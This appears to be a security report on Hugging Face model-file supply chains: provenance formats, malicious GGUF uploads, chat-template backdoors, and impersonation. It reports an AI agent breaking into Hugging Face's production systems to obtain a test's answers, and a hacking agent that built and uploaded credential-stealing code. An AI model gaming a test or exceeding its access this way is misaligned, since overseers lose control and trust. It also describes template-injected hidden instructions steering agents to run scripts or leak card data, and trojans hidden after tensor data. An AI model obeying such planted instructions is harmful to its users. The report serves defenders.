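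The count of 419 descendants is a minimum, because Nguyen and colleagues took the family links from the `base_model` entries and so missed any fine-tune that names no parent. Not every descendant inherits the fault, since saving a fine-tuned model in a safe format leaves the hidden code behind. Protect AI had flagged 43 of the 419, but most of the descendants of `distilbert-student` had not been scanned.

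Developers who load these models seldom seem to check them. Nguyen and colleagues searched 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories for recurring patterns in how developers use flagged models, and none of the patterns included checking the model's origin. Some developers had enabled an option that lets the model's repository run its own code. Because the analysis covers common patterns, it could have missed a few projects that do check.

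### Three proposed formats

A bill of materials lists components in a form that software can read, so a company could use one to find every product that contains a flagged model. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models, and an individual has proposed a third record to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The table compares all three on five items that would help someone judge a GGUF file.

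| Item | CycloneDX | SPDX | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the source | Permits | Permits | Includes |
| Converter version | Permits | Permits | Includes |
| Calibration data | Permits, no dedicated field | Permits, no dedicated field | Omits |
| Chat template | Permits, dedicated field | Permits, no dedicated field | Omits |
| Test results | Permits | Permits | Omits |

None of the three formats clearly requires any of the five items. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires a record to give the format's name and version, but a serial number is optional. A publisher could therefore produce a valid record with all five items missing.

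A publisher can record a model file's provenance in detail. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, uses a Q4_K_M file of Qwen3 8B as an example and identifies it by account, repository, revision and file name. A "pedigree" section lists the model's ancestors, and a "formulation" section describes the tools, their versions, and the inputs and outputs of each step. The guide illustrates formulation with training, but someone quantizing a model could also use it to record the llama.cpp release and the imatrix.

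The guide's examples are less exact than the format allows. One lists Meta's Llama 3.2 3B as the parent of an Unsloth model but omits the revision. Another identifies Qwen 7B's chat template only as "ChatML", the name of a common layout, so the entry would stay the same if someone edited the template. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* has a field for the template's full text, which is a better option. It also has a field for the quantization label, such as `q4_k_m`, but as bartowski's files showed, a label does not determine the quantization recipe.

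SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, divides its format into nine profiles, of which only Core is mandatory. According to SPDX's *AI*, a publisher who chooses the AI profile must give each model exactly one "concluded" licence. This is the licence that the record's author believes applies after looking into it, and it can differ from the label on the model card. The Build profile, SPDX explains, has places for a build's parameters and environment variables, so it is the most natural place to record the build environment, which no publisher in Liu and Tsai's sample recorded.

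Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how an open-source community developed the AI specification. Rajbahadur also worked on the licence audit and Gallaba on SemFin, so some of the same people have measured the gaps and designed a format to fill them. The audit's data and code are public, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the count.

### What the IETF draft leaves out

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements that runs from the training data to each answer a model gives. It is one person's draft, not an IETF standard, and its expiry date was 2 October 2026. Its example of a quantization statement lists the tool as llama.cpp b4567, along with the hashes of source, file and tool mentioned earlier. The draft does not say which of these fields are compulsory.

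For every layer, the example also lists the largest and the average squared difference between the original and quantized weights. Sharif suggests that unusually large differences may be a sign of tampering, and recommends that software reject files whose differences exceed a set limit. This could catch a crude alteration, but not weights that someone prepared before quantization, because quantizing them honestly produces only ordinary rounding errors.

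The draft cites that attack as a reason for the proposal, though it misreports the gap of 88.7 percentage points reported by Egashira and colleagues as a success rate. The draft's procedure for checking a whole chain goes from the running service to the model weights and then to the training data. It has no separate step for the quantization statement, so a verifier would have to add one.

### Official guidance

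On 12 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) asks for a model's name, version, producer, licence and hash, a description of its lineage, and details of its datasets. The guidance distinguishes a model's producer from the record's author, which suits a hub where anyone may want to document someone else's file. The record's author should say if they do not know the version or cannot obtain a hash.

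The guidance has no separate entry for the converter's version, the calibration data or the chat template. Its entry for a tool's name and version refers to the tool that wrote the bill of materials. It mentions the tokenizer as an example of how a model prepares its input. The performance entries cover security tests and measures such as uptime and speed, so a publisher could follow the guidance without reporting whether a quantized model can still write a working program.

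The list is voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts it with parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, which bind companies once they take effect. The OWASP CycloneDX guide points to Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act, which cover the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must prepare. These duties are unlikely to change what a volunteer writes about a quantized copy, because they are aimed at the model's provider and documentation for a regulator does not have to appear on a download page.

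The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that bills of materials should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), which replaces an American list from 2021, also sets out what producers should do, and it applies to all software, including open-source and AI software. The formats are still changing. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announced a new version for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December.

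### What the conversion tool could fill in

Asking uploaders to type in more information is unlikely to work, whichever format is adopted, because many leave out even the licence. The program that makes a GGUF file already has much of this information.

| Entry | Can the tool supply it? | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the finished file | Yes | Hash the download |
| Format of each tensor | Yes, it is already in the file | Read the file |
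| Hash of the input weights | Yes | Hash the published source |
| Tool version and build environment | Yes | Rebuild the file |
| Hash of the imatrix | Yes | Hash the published imatrix |
| Chat template | Yes, it is usually in the file | Compare it with the developer's |
| Parent and revision | Only if the tool downloads the parent itself | Rebuild from the stated revision |
| Licence | It can copy the parent's text | Read the parent's licence |
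| Test results | Only if it runs the tests | Repeat the tests |
| Training data | No | Seldom possible |

The best argument for automation is that it already works on a small scale. Nearly all the llama.cpp releases listed on the model cards in Liu and Tsai's sample came from two publishers' standard templates. If `llama-quantize` wrote its own release number and build settings, every publisher who used it would disclose them without effort. The program could also record a hash of the imatrix instead of the file's location on the publisher's disk.

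Build details stored inside the GGUF file, like the imatrix's folder name in Liu and Tsai's trial, could make the hashes of two rebuilds differ even if every weight matched. A separate record avoids this problem, as long as it contains the hash of the file it describes and is distributed with it.

An entry that a tool writes is still only a declaration, because anyone can edit the record afterwards or run a modified tool. A signature would show only who vouched for the result. Automation mainly removes omissions and honest mistakes, which probably account for most of the gaps on the hub. Detecting a deliberately false entry requires someone to do the work in the table's last column.

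Hugging Face could do the easiest part of that work itself. When an uploader names a parent, the hub could check that the repository exists, record its current revision, and compare the number and dimensions of the tensors. A mismatch would expose some false parents, though a fine-tune usually has the same dimensions as the original and would pass. The page could then label each entry as typed by the uploader, written by a tool or confirmed by the hub, so that readers can tell a guess from a tested link in a family tree.

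## Malicious community uploads found in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark. Five of them held malicious GGUF files, all community uploads from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. By the next day the five had 2,428 downloads, which ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) breaks down by account:

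| Account | Models | Downloads | What the attacker added | What the attack still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows trojan after the weights and, later, a malicious chat template | A user who ran a command that the model printed |
| timdedid | 3, with identical files | 482 | A chat template with a hidden instruction for AI agents | An agent that obeyed and had permission to run commands |

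The attackers advertised all five as "uncensored" models, meaning that someone had modified them to stop refusing harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub had more than 6,500 such models in July. They often come from someone other than the original developer, so users also have to trust whoever modified the model, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out.

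### The chat template and the unread bytes

A chat template lays out the conversation and can also add text of its own. llama.cpp and similar runtimes run templates in a restricted engine with no access to the operating system, so a template cannot start a program. The two attackers instead used their templates to add instructions to the model's input, and the chat window did not show these instructions.

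timdedid's template checked whether the user's latest message contained the words "What is". If so, it added a fake system instruction telling an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

Mir2k's template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted a trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of the computer) from the model file on the user's disk. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

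The attacker had put the trojan after the last tensor. From the table of tensors in a GGUF file, anyone can calculate where the model's data should end:

end of model data = start of the data section + largest value of (tensor position + tensor size)

Suppose a model file's data section starts at byte 6,000,000, and the farthest tensor starts 2,480,000,000 bytes into that section and is 10,000,000 bytes long. The model's data then ends at byte 2,496,000,000. If the file is 2,507,470,000 bytes long, it has 11.47 MB left over, the size of Mir2k's trojan.

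Runtimes read only the ranges listed in the file and don't warn about anything after them. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes.

The trojan was also hard to spot among the extra bytes. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that identify a Windows program.

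The files still loaded and produced answers because neither method changes the weights. Comparing tensors, as Patodiya and Liu and Tsai did, would not detect either method because it ignores the metadata and anything after the last tensor. The files would probably pass a functional test too, although a person reading the answers from Mir2k's final versions would have noticed the strange command at the start of each answer.

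### A harmless template replaced days later

Mir2k was a new account. According to ThreatRoundup, it created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting. The two working models it uploaded on 22 and 24 November already contained the trojan but had harmless templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates twice. The first replacement looked for the model file in one fixed folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile.

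Anyone inspecting the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A scan covers only the files present when it runs, and the publisher can change them an hour later. Scanning again after every change catches problems introduced later, if the scanner checks for the right ones. In this case, comparing the file's length with its tensor table would have revealed the extra bytes from the first day.

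Users can protect themselves from later changes by pinning one revision of the repository, much as IBM pins its version of llama.cpp. For example, a server that downloads its model at every start would have kept the harmless template if it had pinned the 24 November version, but would have received the malicious one two days later if it had been set to fetch the latest version.

Pinning does not make the chosen version safe. The company's pinned file would still have contained the trojan, though without the template that led users to run it. A company that first pinned the model on 27 November would have pinned the version used in the attack. KIberblick recommends recording the file's hash as well. For a GGUF file, the hash also covers the template, unlike a signature on separate weights alone.

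### How reliably template attacks work

Researchers had tested template attacks in the laboratory before Malspark found them on the hub. The largest of these studies, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), modified the templates of 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each modified template added a hidden instruction when the user's message contained a trigger phrase, such as a request to answer precisely, and otherwise behaved like the original.

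They tested the clean and malicious templates, each with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the phrase. To measure factual accuracy, they asked each model 500 questions in each of the four conditions. The table shows averages.

| Measure | Clean template, no trigger | Malicious template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 89.6% | 14.8% |
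| Answers with a visible link chosen by the attacker | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The malicious template made almost no difference until the trigger appeared, and the wrong answers that followed were fluent and plausible, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Under attack, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2 per cent of the questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B answered 67.6 per cent correctly. Models that follow instructions well tended to be more vulnerable, which makes sense because the attack is an instruction. Fogel and colleagues do not claim to have shown a causal link.

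Three of the models gave similar results in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, because all four runtimes apply the template before the model receives any input.

The consequences are worse when the model controls an agent. In one demonstration, an agent buying goods from a mock shop sent the (invented) card details to the researchers' server in all four trials, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, three models carried out the attacker's task in 19 to 69 per cent of cases when the trigger was present and in less than 1 per cent without it.

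Existing defences for agents did little to stop the attack, because they check web pages, emails and tool descriptions for malicious instructions, whereas the template adds its instruction to the system prompt. In a second test, one defence lowered the attack's success rate on Mistral 8B from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent could no longer complete any legitimate task.

*BadTemplate* (2026) reports a similar attack on six open and three closed models, and finds it more effective than earlier prompt-based attacks. The principle is therefore well supported. But the success rates apply only when the trigger appears, and they may not carry over to timdedid's files. The model in those files had 1.7 billion parameters, whereas the agents in the study used models with 8 to 20 billion. A small model may respond to the malicious instructions but fail to use an agent's tools correctly.

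Fogel and colleagues reported the weakness in June 2025. Hugging Face replied within a week that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Malspark found the method in real use 17 months later.

### What the hub's scanners look for

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the hub scans every file with the virus scanner ClamAV at every commit, or recorded change. Mir2k's new templates should therefore have prompted a new scan. But KIberblick, citing the hub's documentation, says the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models has nine billion parameters, which would take 2.25 GB even at 2 bits each, so its file was probably too big to be scanned.

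The maximum file size the hub can scan is not entirely clear. In *ClamAV*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked how the hub could scan files over 2 GB when ClamAV itself can't. Cisco later announced that it would scan every public file on the hub with an updated ClamAV engine.

The hub also shows results from other companies' scanners:

- JFrog's scanner looks for malicious code inside model files, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page.
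- Protect AI's scanner looks for attacks that use pickle, Keras and other model formats.
- VirusTotal compares files with a large database of known malware. Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, describe continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million model and dataset repositories.

These scanners look for dangerous code, but a malicious template contains ordinary template logic and a sentence in plain language. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several such files as a test and published a screenshot of one, a version of Phi-4 that had completed the hub's scan without a warning. They then removed the files. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the five live files that Malspark found.

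A better check would compare each template with the developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this and displays the differences. It would also flag harmless changes, such as the "chat template fixes" that Unsloth advertises, so someone still has to read the flagged changes. That may be manageable because the hub's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. Reviewers could approve each common template once and concentrate on new ones.

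Automatic rules could help with new templates, for example by flagging any that check the user's message for a phrase and then add a system instruction. An attacker who knew the rules could disguise both steps.

### An AI agent that published malicious code

Two days before Malspark's scan, JFrog found a different kind of attack on the hub. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a new account published a supposed fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B on 24 November. The repository contained code to steal passwords and keys from the computer that loaded it and send them to another of the attacker's Hugging Face repositories, so the traffic would have looked like ordinary use of the hub.

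Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had uploaded it, apparently as a test, and published that machine's secrets, including an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from these with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for hacking, had built, uploaded and tested the model using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

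Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, which had no weights. Hugging Face's page for it showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

A "model" without weights can do harm because some repositories include programs. Normally the repository supplies only numbers and settings, and the user's own software does the calculations. If the Transformers library does not support a model's new design, the publisher can add Python files that define it. Hive Security explains that Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

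Turning on that option runs a stranger's code, which can do whatever the user's account can do, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The code runs before the library reads any weights, so checking the weights afterwards is too late to stop it.

The attacker also put the same code into two pickle files in the first repository, where it could run without the option. Recent versions of PyTorch, the library that usually reads such files, block this by default. llama.cpp does not run a repository's Python files, so people who use it with GGUF files avoid this kind of attack.

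### When the consent step failed

The `trust_remote_code` option protects users only if the library enforces it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models, that let a repository run its own code without the user's agreement. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month. The security company Zafran found the flaws, which have three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

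They had a common cause. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker could arrange for the two steps to see different things:

- In the first flaw, an empty setting led the library to look for a file with a particular name. The check ignored that file, but the loader ran it.
- In the second, the library downloaded the settings twice. An attacker who changed them in between, a gap of about 0.3 seconds, could add code after the check had passed.
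- The third entry covers several variants, including one that skipped the check when the user loaded a copy already on disk.

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026. On 1 May, Hugging Face released a fixed version that runs the check when the code loads. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged.

Pinning should have prevented the second flaw, because both downloads would have come from the same fixed revision. It would not have prevented the first, because the malicious file could have been in the repository from the start.

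### A GGUF file that attacks the runtime

The malicious GGUF files from November did nothing until a user or an agent ran a command. A flaw in the runtime can let a file act without that step. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a flaw in the part of llama.cpp that reads GGUF files and rates its severity at 8.9 out of 10.

The flaw was an integer overflow, which happens when a calculation gives a number too large for the space reserved for it. For example, a program might store sizes in a single byte, which can hold values up to 255. If a file lists the sizes of two pieces of data as 200 and 100 bytes, the total should be 300, but the counter restarts from zero after 255 and ends at 44. If the program reserves 44 bytes of memory and then writes 300, it overwrites 256 bytes that belong to something else.

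Real programs use much larger counters, but the person who writes the file can choose enormous sizes. llama.cpp could then read or write outside the memory it reserved. This may crash the program, and in the worst case flaws of this kind let an attacker run code while the file is loading.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in July 2025. OSV lists releases up to b5853 as affected, and its severity rating reflects a published demonstration but no known attacks. Users of an older release stay exposed until they update, even if they check the weights and template carefully.

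### What the scan can and cannot show

Five repositories in 3,273,389 is one in about 655,000. The trailing-data attack works only in GGUF files, so GGUF repositories are a fairer basis for comparison. Faisal counted 226,310 of them, which makes the rate one in about 45,000. The rate was higher for someone looking for uncensored models. If there were still about 6,500 of those in November, five would be one in 1,300.

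All these rates are minimums. Malspark looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, and read the templates without running them. It could have missed a well-disguised template, and it could not have found weights designed to become harmful when quantized. JFrog's 13 repositories were already offline. The number also depends heavily on the definition of "malicious", as Protect AI's much longer list of 16,977 flagged models shows.

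The scan also left out the web applications in Hugging Face's Spaces. A few days later, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported that attackers were using 3,501 Spaces to advertise fake computer game cheats. At least one of the advertised installers contained a program that steals data.

Düzgün's headline describes the 2,428 downloads as more than 2,400 victims, although Düzgün notes in the article that downloads are not people. One person may download a file several times and never run it. Mir2k's early downloaders received the trojan without the trigger, and later ones had to paste an unexplained command into Windows. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

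Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but the files remained a risk on the computers of people who had downloaded them. That day, KIberblick found a copy of timdedid's model still available on Ollama's hub, with 173 downloads. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file on Hugging Face.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

The table compares four safeguards. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of damaged or unusual files to see whether it fails. The last column applies when the user accepts only files from the model's developer or the runtime's maintainers, and nobody has broken into the developer's or maintainers' accounts.

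| Attack | Hub's scanners | Stricter file format | Fuzzing the runtime | First-party files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's trojan and template | Missed it | Blocks the trojan's hiding place, but not the template | No | Yes |
| timdedid's template | Missed it | No | No | Yes |
| First model in the JFrog case | Could find the code in the pickle files | Blocks the pickle files, but not the Python files | No | Yes |
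| Second model in the JFrog case | Showed no warning | No | No | Yes |
| Diffusers flaws | Only if they recognise the code | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Overflow in llama.cpp | Only with a check for impossible sizes | No, the runtime still has to check the sizes | Probably | Yes |

A rule against extra bytes would be an easy improvement, because a runtime can quickly do the calculation from the tensor table. Attackers could respond by hiding the program elsewhere. Düzgün demonstrated two other hiding places in a GGUF file and cites work from 2021 in which researchers hid malware in the weights. An attacker can also leave the program out of the file and have an agent download it, as timdedid did.

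People who already have a suspicious file can check it with gguf-radar, Düzgün's free tool, which looks for hidden bytes and malicious templates. It can also write a clean copy with the same weights, but the copy has a different hash, so the publisher's signature on the original does not cover it. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old at the time, and advises reading its code before using it. A simpler precaution against template attacks is to have the runtime use a template from the model's developer instead of the one in the file.

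Users who downloaded only first-party files would have avoided every attack in the table, but original developers rarely release uncensored versions of their models. For people who want one, limiting what the model can do is more practical. timdedid's instruction was harmless if the user's agent could not run commands, and there would have been little to steal if the agent ran on a separate machine without passwords or keys.

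## Who controls a model's name: impersonation and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Accepting only first-party files doesn't help users unless they can tell which files are first-party. On a hub, most people go by the account name. They assume a Granite file is IBM's because it is in the `ibm-granite` account, and that a file comes from llama.cpp's maintainers because it is in `ggml-org`. A repository's full name on Hugging Face is the account name followed by the model name, as in `ggml-org/gemma-3-4b-it-GGUF`. Account names are unique, but any account can put a famous model's name after the slash.

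### Fake copies of Qwen2

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, according to a Russian news report on the findings, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The campaign began in September. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 and targeted people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on GPU servers.

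The most popular one, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. It held a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server. The code ran only if the user had turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners on the hub looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed the script.

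Alibaba's team publishes as `Qwen`, so the account name should have been a warning. But it may not have looked suspicious, because volunteers often publish small or modified versions that the original developer does not offer.

Pluto cautioned that a download does not necessarily mean an infection. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests that relatively few servers mined for long. In one case, nine machines that probably belonged to the same cluster began mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

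Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. By the time Pluto published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy from another account was still available.

An earlier fake imitated a specific release more closely. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The repository had a model card nearly identical to OpenAI's and included a script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows.

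The fake reached first place on the hub's trending models list. A report on longform.social quotes HiddenLayer's figures of about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believed the attacker had almost certainly inflated these figures. Attackers can fake the popularity that users often look at when they can't judge an account by its name.

### Account names that anyone can register again

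A user who types a model's name correctly can still download a stranger's file. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face user or organisation account and recreate its old repositories under their original names.

The danger is greater if the original owner moved the model to another account first, as a company might after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one so that existing programs keep working, but the redirect breaks if someone registers the old name.

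| | Owner deleted the account | Owner moved the model, then deleted the old account |
|---|---|---|
| Old name before the takeover | The download fails | The hub redirects to the real model |
| Old name after the takeover | The user gets the attacker's file | The user gets the attacker's file |
| Sign that something has changed | An earlier period of failed downloads | None, as long as the replacement seems to work |

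Unit 42 tested the problem on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their computer. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure they got the same permissions as the deployed model's endpoint. They removed the code afterwards.

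Kaggle also offered several models with reusable names, and thousands of open-source projects on GitHub referred to such models. Some of these references were in places a developer might not think to check, such as default settings, example notebooks and comments.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose original account has disappeared and prevents users from deploying them on Vertex AI. Unit 42 describes no equivalent change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and says the risk remained after it discussed the problem with all three companies.

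The demonstrations used models that run code, which an ordinary GGUF file does not do. Someone who took over a GGUF publisher's old name could still replace the weights or the chat template. They could also inherit some of the publisher's reputation, because other people's model cards would still list the old name as the parent.

### What the July 2026 intruder reached

Both of these methods leave the hub's own systems intact. An intruder inside the hub could in principle change the files in a genuine account. In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

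Hugging Face published two accounts of the damage. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that the company's services used. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), from 27 July, reconstructed the intrusion in detail. According to its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. The agent also read some records of searches on the dataset server.

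| Part of Hugging Face | What the agent reached | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Public models and Spaces | No confirmed access | Unaffected |
| Datasets | Five, with names and files that suggest test solutions | No others affected |
| Dataset server's internal database | Read access | No changes and no bulk copying |
| Service credentials | Several | Revoked and replaced |
| The company's source code | Write access | No unauthorised changes |
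| Published software packages and container images | No confirmed alteration | Match their expected hashes |

The write access to source code was potentially the most serious for people who download models, because anyone who can change the hub's software might be able to change what it delivers without touching a developer's account. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face reviewed its code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its automated workflows. It also compared its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) with their expected hashes.

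The evidence about model files is less direct. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, and by 27 July it had concluded that none were affected. This conclusion is credible, since the agent was looking for test answers and the company had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. But it is the company's own, and noze noted that no independent forensic analysis had yet confirmed it. Someone who had recorded a model's hash before the intrusion could check the file without relying on Hugging Face.

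Hugging Face closed the routes that the agent had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also put stricter controls on what can run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The last change matters because much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agent entered the production systems on Saturday 11 July and that Hugging Face cut off its access on the Monday.

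The company did not report any theft of users' access tokens, which let a program download or upload files in a user's name, but it advised users to replace their tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) shows that the public did not learn of the intrusion until 16 July, three days after it ended. Anyone who downloaded a model during those days had no reason to take extra care.

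### One download by name and by hash

Suppose a company called Example Lab publishes a file called `writer-Q4_K_M.gguf`. In March a user tests it, likes it and writes a script to install it on other computers. The user also records the repository's revision and the file's SHA-256 hash. In June Example Lab deletes its account. In July a stranger registers the account name and uploads a different file under the old file name.

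In August the user sets up a new computer. The script could contain either of these commands, with the revision shortened here:

```
hf download example-lab/writer-GGUF writer-Q4_K_M.gguf

hf download example-lab/writer-GGUF writer-Q4_K_M.gguf --revision 4be1c07…
```

After either command, the script could also compute the hash of the file and compare it with the one from March.

| Method | What the script asks for | Result in August |
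|---|---|---|
| Name only | The current file at this address | It installs the stranger's file |
| Name and revision | The version recorded in March | The download fails, because the new repository has no such version |
| Name, then hash check | The current file, which must have hash `9a41…` | The downloaded file has hash `e07b…`, so the script rejects it |

The one-line llama.cpp command for Gemma 4 in the first section specifies only a name and a quantization label, so it works like the case in the first row. Unit 42 recommends specifying the revision as well, or checking the model and then keeping a copy in private storage.

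A revision identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents and history. If the stranger had saved the old history and uploaded it again, the March revision would exist, but it would still refer to Example Lab's original file. Unless the download program checks the bytes, the user has to either trust the hub to deliver the right ones for that revision or compare the file with a hash recorded elsewhere.

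A hash can also identify a file under a different name on another hub. KIberblick recognised timdedid's malicious model on Ollama from the hashes Ollama lists for the model's parts, so it didn't have to download the file.

However, a hash copied from an impostor's page will match the impostor's file. The first hash must come from a reliable source, such as the developer's website or a copy the user has already tested. Pinning also preserves faults, such as the missing pre-tokenizer entry in GGUF files made before the 2024 repair.

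### What each safeguard covers

The table shows how six safeguards would work against four ways of misusing a name.

| Safeguard | Lookalike account | Re-registered name | Stolen upload token | Intruder controls the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organisation badge | Yes, if users look for it | Yes, if the hub checks the new owner | No | No |
| Signed commits | No, impostors can sign too | Yes, if users know the old key | Yes, if users require the signature | Only if users check the key elsewhere |
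| Short-lived upload credentials | No | No | Usually | No |
| Pinned revision | No | Yes | Yes, for later changes | Only if the user's software checks the contents |
| File hash from a reliable source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signature checked against an outside identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A verified badge means the hub has confirmed which organisation an account belongs to. It would have helped someone choosing between OpenAI's Privacy Filter and the fake. But because the badge applies to the account, a thief who uploads a file to a genuine account also benefits from it. The badge also disadvantages volunteers, who may have no organisation for the hub to verify.

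Publishers using signed commits, the older Hugging Face system, sign each upload with their own key. The hub still accepts unsigned changes, and few publishers sign, so most users have no reason to find a missing signature odd.

Short-lived credentials reduce the harm from a leak. An automated release workflow like IBM's could request a credential that covers one upload and expires minutes later. Someone who found it in an old log could not use it, whereas a permanent token would still work. Short-lived credentials offer no protection if an intruder controls the system that issues them.

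TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that after an earlier intrusion, in 2024, Hugging Face abolished tokens shared by a whole organisation, to make actions easier to trace, and improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens. The company also planned to replace its older read and write tokens with fine-grained ones, which allow access only to chosen resources. A thief with a fine-grained token can damage fewer repositories, but may still be able to replace the files in one of them.

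The strongest protection is a signature that users check against an identity they learned outside the hub. If they got IBM's signing email address from the model card, for example, an intruder who controlled the hub could replace the model, the signature and the address together. IBM could guard against this by also publishing the address on its own website.

### The case for and against one large hub

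Having most models on one hub makes some kinds of protection much easier. The operator can scan every upload and remove a dangerous file for everyone, as Hugging Face did with the 13 repositories in the JFrog case. A large company can also afford to investigate a serious attack. In July, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. A small volunteer-run hub might not have discovered what the intruder had reached.

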